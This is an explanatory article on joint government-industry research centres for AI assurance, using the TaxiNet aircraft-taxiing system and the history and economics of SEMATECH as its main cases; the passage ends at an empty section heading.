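# Government-industry research centres for AI assurance

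## What is a cooperative research centre, and what is AI assurance?

A cooperative research centre is an organisation in which government and companies share the cost and direction of research, often with universities. AI assurance is the work of producing and judging evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, such as safety or reliability, in a stated use. Manufacturers and armed forces want to use machines that learned their behaviour from data, but the established ways of showing that a machine is safe do not suit such machines well. Several governments have therefore funded research into new assurance methods, which are repeatable procedures, tools or sets of criteria for producing or judging the evidence. They have often asked industry to share the cost.

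The usual model for joint work of this kind is SEMATECH, a research consortium that US chip makers and the federal government set up in 1987. Australia's Trusted Autonomous Systems centre, Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, the French programme Confiance.ai and the AI Consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since taken up some form of assurance.

### Assurance and its neighbours

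The term "assurance" comes from accounting, and its meaning for AI is not settled. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, treats it as the discovery, assessment and management of risk over a system's whole life. *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that Lukasz Szpruch, a professor who spoke at an ICAEW conference, thinks no fixed definition exists yet.

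These differences matter less in practice than they seem to. Every version needs a requirement, some evidence and a person who has to be convinced, usually someone who did not build the system. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) call the aim "justified confidence". "Justified" is the more important word, because a company can be confident in its product without evidence.

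Capability research aims to make a system do more, such as read runway markings in fog. Alignment research aims to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended. Assurance research studies how to tell whether either has succeeded. The three overlap, because a test that finds a failure also helps developers fix it.

Auditing is harder to separate from assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two in three ways: audits examine a system's outcomes, while assurance also examines the process behind them; audits usually come after deployment; and audits tend to be punitive, while assurance can help the developer improve. The UK government, however, counts bias audits and compliance audits as assurance techniques. The British usage is more practical here, since an audit is one way of judging evidence.

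Regulation, unlike assurance, has the force of law. A regulator decides which risks are acceptable and whether a product may go into use. Assurance supplies the evidence that the regulator judges. In the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, assurance covers all the activities and documents that justify calling the risks acceptable.

### From requirement to approval: an aircraft on a taxiway

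TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA. A camera on the wing films the taxiway or runway ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error, or CTE) and the angle between its nose and that line. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera supplies the next image. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) identifies the camera and the network as the main difficulty. The network was trained on a finite set of images, and in service it encounters lighting, weather and camera faults that were not in that set.

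Engineers write the requirement by working back from the accident they want to prevent. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) includes a hazard analysis in which obscured markings or a faulty controller cause an aircraft to exceed its permitted offset. If nothing intervenes, the aircraft can run off the side of the runway. Boeing set the permitted offset for TaxiNet at 1.5 metres, so the requirement is |CTE| ≤ 1.5 m at all times.

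That requirement applies to the whole aircraft, though, so somebody still has to work out how accurate the network must be and in which conditions. With ordinary avionics software, engineers break a requirement down until each piece of source code traces back to a function. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft standard by the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that this fails for machine learning because training produces the model's detailed design, which engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs. The first new method TaxiNet would need is a replacement for traceability.

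Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) gathered test evidence in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* by running TaxiNet in a flight simulator while their software varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres off the centreline, they relaxed the requirement so that it had to come within 1.5 metres of the line within ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. TaxiNet met this requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

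The team then looked for causes. TaxiNet failed consistently in early-morning light and where another runway crossed its own and the markings disappeared. On clear afternoons its performance was erratic because the aircraft's own shadow was in the picture, and it steadied when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, every failed case passed, so the network was at fault. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, but the network still handled the crossing badly.

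Testing like this is good at finding failures and much weaker at showing that none remain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, asks in its guidance for evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the declared operating conditions, and suggests dividing those conditions into small boxes and checking each one. Dividing each of n conditions into k slices gives kⁿ boxes. In the TaxiNet test, ten slices for each of the five continuous conditions, combined with six types of cloud, give 600,000 boxes, and 4,000 runs can test fewer than 1% of them. So a second missing method is a way to argue for full coverage without testing every box.

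Simulation alone would not be enough in any case. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) gathered the views of six British regulatory and assurance bodies on autonomous inspection robots. The expected evidence included both physical and simulated tests, as well as guarantees that human operators could step in.

The developer then assembles the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) built one part of such a case for a taxiing system that industrial partners supplied in the same DARPA programme. The claim was that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline. A statistical model used the camera images, the network's estimates and a detector of unfamiliar images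 to keep updating the probability that the aircraft was within this limit, which was about 95% in the scenario they show. If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, the claim no longer held, and the system could slow down or stop.

The extra statistical model proved useful in one overcast midday test, where it flagged 99% of the real violations and the network's own estimates flagged 1%. It also raised false alarms in a fifth of the situations that were fine. The 30% threshold is the weak point. Asaadi and colleagues relied on their partners' engineering judgement to balance runway overruns against needless stops, and a regulator would want a better reason for choosing 30%. They also left for later the question of whether the software that runs the model is dependable.

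The last step is approval, which is hypothetical for an experimental system. Existing US rules would already require the system to perform its intended function and not introduce an unacceptable hazard. The FAA wrote that the industry lacks a method of showing that AI meets these requirements. The draft standard ED-324 should supply part of one. It covers only models that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples and that do not change in service, which would suit TaxiNet. It also stops at assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five-step scale, so it could not be used if the safety assessment rated a runway departure as hazardous or catastrophic. No single technique is likely to provide the whole method. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a literature review which found that mathematical proof, monitoring in operation and restrictions on system design each meet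 only some of the objectives of certification.

### Standard, guideline, regulation, certificate

Research can change what a regulator accepts through standards, guidelines, regulations and certificates, terms that are easy to confuse. A standard is a way of doing something that a standards body adopts once its participants reach consensus. It is voluntary until a law or a buyer requires it. A guideline is advice, which any organisation can issue. For instance, SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains how to apply an existing aviation document and warns against treating its recommendations as regulatory requirements. A regulation is binding law, such as the European Union's AI Act. A certificate records that a specific product, process or organisation has met a standard or legal requirement, normally after a formal check called a conformity assessment.

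A document's title does not always show whether it is a guideline or a standard. The 2025 presentation of ED-324 gave the document a name containing the word "guidelines", but it is a draft standard, and its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. A standard is linked to regulation when regulators recognise it as what aviation lawyers call a means of compliance, so that a company that follows the standard satisfies the rules. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, says that regulators are expected to recognise ED-324 in this way.

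Developing standards and regulations for AI in aviation is slow. The joint committee behind ED-324 formed in 2019 and in August 2025 was aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. A research project with three years of funding can easily end before anyone can adopt its results.

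### Who pays, who chooses, who works, who owns

The table compares five common forms of joint research body on the four points where they differ most. It describes the usual arrangement for each form, and individual agreements depart from it.

| Form and example | Who pays | Who chooses projects | Who does the work | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership consortium (SEMATECH) | Member companies, sometimes with a public grant | The members | Consortium staff, staff on loan from members, contractors | The consortium or its members |
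| Time-limited research centre (Trusted Autonomous Systems) | Government, through a fixed-term grant, and partners, in cash or staff time | A board, within the purpose of the grant | Universities, companies and public laboratories | Whoever the project agreement names |
| Contract research institute (Fraunhofer) | The state, through a base grant, and clients, who pay for projects | Clients for commissioned work, the institute for the rest | The institute's permanent staff | The contract decides; the institute often keeps its general know-how |
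| Agreement-based consortium (NIST AI Consortium) | Each party bears its own costs | The public laboratory, with members' advice | Members and laboratory staff, in task groups | The agreement decides |
| Government contract programme (DARPA's Assured Autonomy) | Government alone | The agency | Companies and universities under contract | Usually the contractor, with a licence for the government |

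Some bodies mix the forms. Confiance.ai, for example, combined a fixed term with industrial partners who brought their own problems to it.

*Collaborative R&D*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of American experience up to the 1990s, found that most industry-led consortia, including SEMATECH, funded projects with a horizon of three to five years, although economic theory gave reason to expect longer-range research. Most also tried to protect what they jointly created, which limits its spread to others. The conflict between protecting results and spreading them is sharper when taxpayers have provided part of the money.

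The agreement-based form is the loosest. Companies and other organisations join NIST's consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the US contract under which a federal laboratory and outside parties work together. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, and receive no federal money under the agreement. US law lets the laboratory assign the rights in joint inventions to companies, while the government keeps a non-exclusive licence. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, one of the task groups writes "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts of standards to be handed over to the private bodies that adopt standards.

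DARPA's programme is not a cooperative research centre, because government alone funds it. The comparison includes it because it shows what public money does without shared funding, and because its subject is closely related to AI assurance. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page describes the aim as continual assurance, in which engineers provisionally establish a system's safety at design time, then keep monitoring and re-evaluating it in operation. The programme's intended output was a set of publicly available tools.

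### Four tests

A cooperative research centre should be judged first on whether its members tell each other what they would rather keep quiet, such as the failures of their own products, and whether its results reach organisations that did not help fund it. Published tools and data count as evidence of sharing, unlike a long membership list.

Independence is the freedom to reach and publish a finding that a paying party dislikes. The TaxiNet study had a modest degree of it. Boeing gave the university team the network without describing the training images, so that the team would not know in advance where the gaps were, and the published paper reports that Boeing's system failed in nearly half of the runs. However, two of the paper's five authors worked for Boeing, and the system was experimental, with no customers who might be alarmed by the result.

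A body can pass that test and still be captured, meaning that its questions, methods or findings are steered towards the interests of those it depends on. For example, it may answer honestly but choose questions that don't threaten those interests. The pressure can come from companies or politicians, and it is hard to see from outside because its main effect is that some projects are never proposed. How well a body resists capture depends on who picks its projects and whether it could survive losing its largest funder.

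Adoption means documented use of a method outside the project that developed it, in a standard, a regulator's guidance, a purchase requirement or a product approval. Papers and downloads do not count. Several research groups have used the taxiing problem as a test case, which suggests that the problem is useful, but a method from that work counts as adopted only when someone relies on it to approve, buy or sell a product.

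## Why would rival firms and a government pay jointly for assurance research?

Any company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft needs the two methods missing from the taxiing example: a replacement for traceability and a way to argue for full coverage of the operating conditions. The first company to develop them pays the whole cost, but its rivals can use them too once a regulator accepts them, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do the work. If none of them waits, several companies pay for the same work in secret. Economists have modelled both problems since the 1980s, mainly with manufacturing in mind.

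### Coordination and sharing

Flamm and Wang distinguish two forms of cooperation in *SEMATECH Revisited*. In coordination, firms jointly commit to research budgets that take account of spillovers, which are the benefits other firms get from one firm's research without paying for it. In sharing, firms pool results so that they pay for each piece of work only once, which can save money even when there would have been no spillovers.

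The spillover coefficient, β, is the dollar value of the research a firm's rival receives free for every dollar the firm spends on research. The rival gains nothing when β is 0 and benefits as much as the firm that paid when β is 1.

Whether coordination raises or lowers research depends on β, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin showed in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Their model has two firms that sell the same product, and research lowers the cost of making it. If firm 1 does x₁ of research and firm 2 does x₂, firm 1's unit cost falls from A to A − x₁ − βx₂. The firms choose their research first and then compete on output, and firm 1 ends up producing

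q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

where a is the price at which nobody buys and b is how fast the price falls as output rises. The important part is the last term in the brackets. Firm 2's research helps firm 1 through the spillover and harms it by making firm 2 a cheaper competitor, and these effects cancel when β is one half. Above that, each firm's research is on balance a gift to the other. Firms acting alone then do too little, and an agreement to maximise joint profit makes them do more. Below one half, each firm's research on balance harms the other, so the same agreement makes them do less.

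When bγ = 2, where γ sets how steeply the cost of research rises, cooperating firms do 78% more research than firms acting alone if β = 0.8, and 40% less if β = 0.2. Even with large spillovers, cooperating firms do less research than would be best for society, because customers receive part of the benefit as lower prices.

When rivals do all their research in a joint laboratory and share everything, β is 1 by design, and the amount of usable research depends heavily on how they fund the laboratory. According to Flamm and Wang, the models predict the most usable research when the members set the budget together and the least when each member chooses its own contribution, because each then hopes to rely on what the others pay. This is why consortia tend to have compulsory dues.

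### The formula for effective research

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, wanted to know what membership of SEMATECH should do to a chip maker's own research budget. They wrote a member's effective research as

RE = RI + (1 + λ)θRS

- RE is effective research, the amount of usable knowledge the firm obtains, measured in dollars of its own research.
- RI is the firm's spending on independent research.
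- RS is the sum of all members' contributions to the consortium.
- λ is the subsidy rate, so λ = 1 means that the government adds a dollar to every dollar of contributions.
- θ is the usefulness to this firm of a dollar of consortium research, compared with a dollar spent in its own laboratory. It may be higher for large firms, which have more say over the programme.

Suppose that all N members are alike and that each pays a share s of its sales in dues. RS is then Ns times one firm's sales, so the consortium supplies each member with effective research worth (1 + λ)θNs of its sales. The model treats this as a perfect substitute for the firm's own research. As long as the firm still does some research itself, one more dollar of effective research costs what it did before and is worth what it was before, so the firm wants the same RE as before it joined. It gets there by cutting its own research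 by exactly the amount that the consortium supplies:

fall in independent research = (1 + λ)θNs

fall in total research spending = (1 + λ)θNs − s

SEMATECH began with 14 members, who paid dues of 1% of their semiconductor sales, and a subsidy that roughly matched those dues. Independent research should therefore fall by 28θ% of sales. Total research should fall by less, (28θ − 1)% of sales, because dues are research spending too. If θ = 0.1, the falls are 2.8% and 1.8% of sales.

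A member with sales of $1 billion pays dues of $10 million. Fourteen such members contribute $140 million, and the government doubles it to $280 million. At θ = 0.1, that total is worth $28 million of in-house research to each member. Each member cuts its own programme by that amount and, after paying dues, is $18 million better off.

The true value of θ is unknown, but Irwin and Klenow could show that it was below 0.36. SEMATECH's members had been spending about 10% of sales on research. If θ had been 0.36, the consortium would have replaced all of that research, but the members still did most of their research themselves.

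In this model the subsidy buys no new knowledge. Without it, each firm in the example would cut its own research by $14 million and gain $4 million from joining. With it, each firm gains $18 million and has the same effective research as before, so the public money becomes profit. A subsidy can also sustain a wasteful consortium. Unsubsidised firms gain from joining only if θ is above 1/14, or about 0.07, but a one-for-one subsidy lowers that threshold to 0.036. Between those values, firms gain from joining even though dues and public money together cost more than the research they replace. Members' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a subsidised centre is worth its cost.

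### When a subsidy is justified

Irwin and Klenow conclude that sharing alone does not justify a subsidy, since firms that can save money by pooling research will do so anyway. They do see a case for one under what they call the commitment hypothesis, in which members coordinate by promising to spend more on research with large spillovers. But a firm can refuse to join, or leave (SEMATECH asked for two years' notice), and still get part of the benefit, so the government has to make membership attractive. Benefits that reach firms outside the consortium are a further reason for public money.

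Irwin and Klenow took lower research spending by members as a sign of sharing. Flamm and Wang think lower spending is not clear evidence of sharing, because coordination also reduces spending when spillovers are small.

Flamm and Wang also doubt that consortium research simply replaces members' own research. To illustrate their counterexample, suppose two companies each need $30 million of preliminary work, then $20 million of work on a product of their own that will earn $45 million. Alone, each would spend $50 million to earn $45 million, so neither starts. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and both go ahead. Total research spending rises from nothing to $70 million, without any spillovers. Assurance could easily work like this, since a company may not develop a product if it sees no way of getting approval.

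Their other objection is that if sharing makes members more profitable, it attracts new firms into the industry, and the newcomers' research makes up for some of the members' cuts.

These are good objections to the prediction that sharing must reduce research, but they are not arguments for a subsidy. The two companies in the example each make $10 million by cooperating and need no public money to do it. Flamm and Wang offer a better argument for a subsidy, based on a point the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. An inventor who cannot charge each user what the invention is worth to that user earns less than society gains, even if nobody copies it. But they add that firms racing for a patent can do too much research. Theory therefore gives no general answer, and a government has to ask of each project whether anyone would have paid for it anyway.

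The savings from sharing are probably smaller than the formula implies. As the review in Issues in Science and Technology points out, a firm needs its own researchers in a field before it can absorb a consortium's results, so some duplication is unavoidable. Some duplication is also useful because, according to the same review, an industry with a single technical vision may overlook better approaches, especially while a technology is young. That risk applies to AI assurance, where nobody yet knows which way of arguing for full coverage will work.

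### Evidence from Japanese consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, tested the theory on consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of which had usable data. Officials at the Japanese Patent Office identified the patent classes closest to each consortium's goals. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project, and compared them with the patents of similar firms that had not joined, controlling for research spending. The comparison matters because governments like to start consortia in fields that are already growing, where patenting would have risen anyway.

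Members gained only a small advantage, about 5% in US patents, in the comparison that best controls for differences between firms.

Members' lead tended to stall or shrink between the fourth and eighth years, around the time the average consortium was ending, and then grew substantially. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from joint research, so a member had a reason to keep a discovery to itself until the project ended. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that members did this, although members may also have needed time to build on what they had learned.

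The most consistent finding about design was that firms whose patents covered similar technologies gained more from working together, as the theory predicts where spillovers are large. Firms that sold into the same product markets gained less in some comparisons, but this effect disappeared in the strictest ones. In a smaller set of consortia whose managers had answered a survey, basic research produced better results than applied research, and centralising the work made no clear difference. Budgets explained surprisingly little. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this to mean that design matters more than money. However, they had to assume that each budget was split equally between members and years, and errors in the spending data could produce the same result.

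Their earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), found that frequent participation raised members' research spending and productivity. Sharing alone would have lowered spending, so at least some of these consortia did more than remove duplication.

It is less clear whether members should come from different industries. In Sakakibara's model, a diverse membership increases spillovers and leads firms to do more of their own research so that they can learn from one another. But in the survey data, a wide mix of industries was associated with worse results in one comparison and made no clear difference in another. For assurance, the safest reading is that members should face the same technical problem and, if possible, sell to different customers. An aircraft maker and a train maker that both rely on camera-based neural networks would fit. This evidence is indirect, however, because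 patent counts do not measure whether a test catches unsafe products.

### How assurance differs from other joint research

Assurance methods should have unusually large spillovers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research is mostly intangible, so it spreads easily to other firms, and that its costs come up front, so firms probably do too little of the exploratory kind. A secret assurance method is also of limited use, because it is meant to convince a regulator or a buyer, who will trust it more if other companies use it and outside experts have tried to break it. A firm may therefore want its rivals to adopt its assurance method, whereas it would rarely want them to adopt its cheaper way of making chips.

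Firms also have a reason to cooperate because one firm's accident can bring stricter rules and lost customers for the whole industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI laboratories whose research all adds to a single hazard, and finds that publishing safety findings has different effects from publishing capability findings. When firms share a hazard, each benefits from the others' safety work even if it learns nothing from it. Adding this benefit to d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model would let cooperation raise research at values of β below one half. The strength of this effect in practice is uncertain, since an accident can also send a firm's customers to its competitors.

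Joint funding does not suit every kind of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build it into their services. The firms bear the cost of accidents. Each can pay for extra safety training that helps only its own service, and competition makes them spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profit. With five firms whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm gains 2.3 times as much from lowering its own costs as the industry does, because much of its gain comes at its rivals' expense. An agreement among the firms would remove that incentive and reduce safety spending, even if antitrust law allowed it.

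The provider's safety training helps every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates with each one, so it may invest too little. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider, partly financed by taxes on the companies involved, could help. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, where the gap between private and public interest is presumably wider.

The largest difference is that assurance research can hurt the firm that pays for it. In the models of ordinary research, new knowledge lowers a firm's costs or, at worst, does nothing, but a good test may reveal that a product on sale is unsafe. If Boeing had been selling TaxiNet, the system's runway departures in the simulator would have interested customers, regulators and lawyers. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, make a similar point about the detailed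 records that AI companies keep of their systems in use. These records can show bias, privacy leaks or manipulative behaviour, and the paper calls the companies' secrecy "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

Neither coordination nor sharing solves this problem. Coordination can make it worse, because members that maximise their joint profit would spend nothing on a test that most of their products are likely to fail.

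### Which projects need public money

Firms will pay for most testing of their own products, at least when they bear the cost of failure. Retraining a network on images it misclassified, for example, is an ordinary development expense. Firms will also fund some shared tools without government help, such as a simulator that several of them need, if the tool saves them more than they pay in dues.

Companies' publications give a rough idea of their other priorities. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five large AI companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. Only 4% of their papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six papers concerned behavioural risks such as persuasion,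 and none covered addiction.

Universities had no products to protect, yet their share was only 6%, so commercial interest cannot be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also stress that outside researchers cannot get the data. Published papers also miss whatever companies study in private, but those findings do not help a regulator or another firm.

The case for public money is strongest for research on general methods, such as a replacement for traceability or a way to argue for full coverage. This research is precompetitive, meaning that rivals can all use the results before they compete on products. It benefits regulators, the public and firms that did not pay for it, and it may take longer than most industry-led consortia plan for. Public money is also needed when the people harmed are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason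 to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Firms may prefer that some projects not be done. Likely examples are public comparisons of members' products, shared databases of failures, studies of how a product affects its users over several years, and research into whether an accepted safety threshold is too lax. A firm that expects to do well may welcome a comparison, but the others can vote against it. Matching grants do little here, since they halve the cost of developing a test but don't reduce the damage to a firm that fails it. A government that wants this work done has to choose some of the projects itself and insist on publication. This is difficult in a body that depends on its members' goodwill and is therefore open to capture.

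A government can also change what firms want by refusing to approve systems without assurance evidence. An aircraft maker that cannot sell its system until a regulator accepts a test has a reason to help pay for the test, even if its present design might fail it. The developer of a chatbot already on sale has much less reason to do so.

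## What did SEMATECH achieve?

American chip makers joined SEMATECH because they were losing to Japanese companies, which overtook the US industry in 1985 as the world's leading producers of semiconductors. No regulator pushed them to join. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled in *The U.S. Experience* (2003), the proceedings of a National Research Council symposium, that Japanese plants brought 98% of their wafers (the silicon discs that become chips) to the end of the production line, while US plants managed 80–90%. He said Japanese plants also processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment. SEMATECH therefore worked on manufacturing and left chip design to its members.

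### Members and money

Fourteen companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, set up the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 and 1988. Together they had about 80% of US chip-making capacity. The Defense Department paid part of the cost because an advisory board had warned that the industry's decline could threaten national security. The department had DARPA oversee the consortium. Only US-owned companies could join.

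SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year, of which the federal government paid just under half. Members owed 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, so a company with sales of $50 million paid 2% and one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. Companies that joined late owed dues for every year they had missed, which was meant to stop them from waiting to see whether SEMATECH worked.

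*Federal Research* (1992), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, drew on interviews with ten US chip makers outside the consortium. Most said they were too small to afford the minimum contribution. Essentially no new US companies ever joined, which Moore counted among SEMATECH's disappointments.

### From its own factory to its suppliers' machines

The founders planned to spend more than 80% of the budget inside SEMATECH, on an experimental factory in Austin, Texas, that would demonstrate better manufacturing methods. DARPA doubted the plan. Before releasing money in May 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to write a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20% of the budget outside the consortium. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) found that both SEMATECH and the Defense Department were satisfied with DARPA's oversight, which had improved the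 planning.

The factory still fell short of expectations. According to Moore, some members expected to receive next-generation technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH also found that it could do little to improve manufacturing without running a factory at full volume.

In 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from US suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that those suppliers might not survive, and it shifted its spending towards them. By 1991 about 48% of the budget went to outside research, mostly under contracts with makers of equipment and materials, and SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. It had also cut back its plans for memory chips and had to get rid of machines it had ordered for them, including a tester that cost $500,000 in 1989 and sold for $105,000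 two years later.

In a typical contract, SEMATECH shared the cost of improving a machine or developing a new one, and members sometimes tested the result on their own production lines. The largest effort, at $145 million between 1988 and 1992, was on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips. Japanese companies held more than 80% of that market. GAO's briefing *Federal Research* (July 1992) reported that the two US suppliers had since brought out machines that closed the technical gap, and that several members had bought or planned to use them. It was too early to tell whether the machines would sell widely. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) had found that two projects with SEMATECH's principal suppliers were behind schedule.

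Some of SEMATECH's most useful work was simple coordination. The equipment maker Silicon Valley Group was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for a single product because its customers had asked for different things. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, the first ten subsystems became the standard version, and development took nine months less.

SEMATECH also gave its members common ways to judge a machine. At least eight members adopted its model for combining a machine's purchase price, running costs and share of good chips. SEMATECH also had a procedure for qualifying new equipment, in which engineers ran designed experiments to find a machine's best settings, then ran it for long periods to see whether it kept up its performance. This procedure is close to an assurance method, but for factory equipment.

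LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that it had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips towards giving cash to equipment companies. Their complaint had merit, because members can keep a better process to themselves, but a supplier wants to sell a better machine to everyone, and in 1991 SEMATECH had relaxed the rules that gave members exclusive access.

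The change was probably right for most of the others. *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) concluded that the original aims proved hard to achieve and that the more modest ones produced significant, tangible results. SEMATECH had promised to restore US leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it to show by then that it could make state-of-the-art chips with US equipment alone, which was its technical target. But meeting that target would bring the US level with Japan in equipment, and Japanese companies would still make each chip more cheaply.

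### The end of the subsidy and the end of SEMATECH

Congress had never decided what would justify ending SEMATECH's federal funding. In 1992, GAO suggested several tests, such as whether US chip makers had caught up, and listed the option of cutting the government's share a little each year. SEMATECH officials proposed continuing the funding until one of the largest members withdrew.

In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its federal grant, and the funding ended in fiscal 1996 after totalling about $850 million. Moore said the decision surprised Washington, "where programs seem to have a life of their own". Giving up the grant may have been less of a sacrifice than it looked, as Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an implicit agreement in 1987 that federal funding would stop after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded.

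By then the members had a reason to work with foreign companies. The industry wanted to move to larger, 300-millimetre wafers, and equipment makers could not afford to serve customers who switched at different times. SEMATECH began a joint project with foreign chip makers in 1995, created International SEMATECH in 1998 and merged into it the next year. The new body had 13 members, five of them foreign. It later expanded in Albany, New York. It had 15 members when it signed a $600 million agreement there, according to *Chip Consortium Plans $600M UAlbany Expansion* (2007).

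Intel's departure became public in March 2015. The company had given the required two years' notice. Its spokesman said in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Week In Review* that Intel could reach its goals "through other organizations and methods". Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC left too. In May SEMATECH lost its independence and became part of the State University of New York's Polytechnic Institute.

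Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor R&D Crisis?* offers two explanations. An unnamed former member blamed a recent move from member funding to a public-private model under the state of New York, which weakened the companies' authority over the consortium. Risto Puhakka of the market research firm VLSI Research pointed to mergers, which had left fewer possible partners, and thought that members were asking what they got for their money. The two explanations are compatible, but the second has more support, since many of the same companies also belonged to Imec, a rival research centre in Belgium, and could save money by supporting fewer organisations.

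### Did members spend less on research?

Most of the economic argument about SEMATECH concerns Irwin and Klenow's estimate that it led members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year. They used company accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 US firms whose main business was semiconductors. This excluded IBM, AT&T, Motorola and other members with broader businesses, so the sample contained only six of the 14 members. They then estimated how membership changed a firm's research spending as a share of sales, allowing for the previous year's share, the firm's age, lasting differences between firms and industry-wide swings.

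Members' research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while other firms' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After statistical controls, membership appeared to lower the share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. Irwin and Klenow estimated the dollar amount for 1991, when the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent 10.6% of that on research. Without SEMATECH, by their estimate, these firms would have spent 1.4 points more, or 12% of sales, a difference of about $300 million. The estimate assumes that SEMATECH affected neither chip sales nor other firms' research.

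If the estimate is right, most of the members' gain came from the subsidy. In Irwin and Klenow's formula, a fall of 1.4 points means members saved 2.4% of sales on their own research by paying dues of 1%. Without the government's matching money, the same dues would have saved them only 1.2%. If the true fall was 1.0 point, they would have just broken even without the subsidy.

Another result in the same paper casts doubt on the estimate. Members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 percentage points relative to other firms, several times what savings on research alone would have added. Something else was probably helping the members, and if it raised their sales, it would also have lowered research as a share of sales. Estimates for investment and productivity were too imprecise to be useful. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 past and present members directly, but only five replied. Three reported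 no change in their total research and two reported a reduction.

Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. The headings on two sets of figures had been swapped. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 points, was a fall of 0.01 in their rerun. The comparison group was also odd, since ten of the 71 firms designed chips without making them and another 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors. All six members belonged to a small group of companies that made a broad range of chips.

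Without the least comparable firms, the estimates from the original data that gave more weight to larger firms still showed members cutting research by about 2% of sales in the long run. When Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the period to 1998, the estimates became more erratic, although the extra data should have made them more precise. Among the broad chip makers, SEMATECH was estimated to raise members' research by 2.3% of sales in the long run if every firm had equal weight, but to cut it by 8.7% if firms were weighted by their assets.

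Flamm and Wang concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced members' research somewhat, but that the model did not describe the industry well. The $300 million figure is therefore best treated as a guess. Even a reliable figure would not show whether SEMATECH was worthwhile, because members could have spent less and learned just as much.

### Did members get their money's worth?

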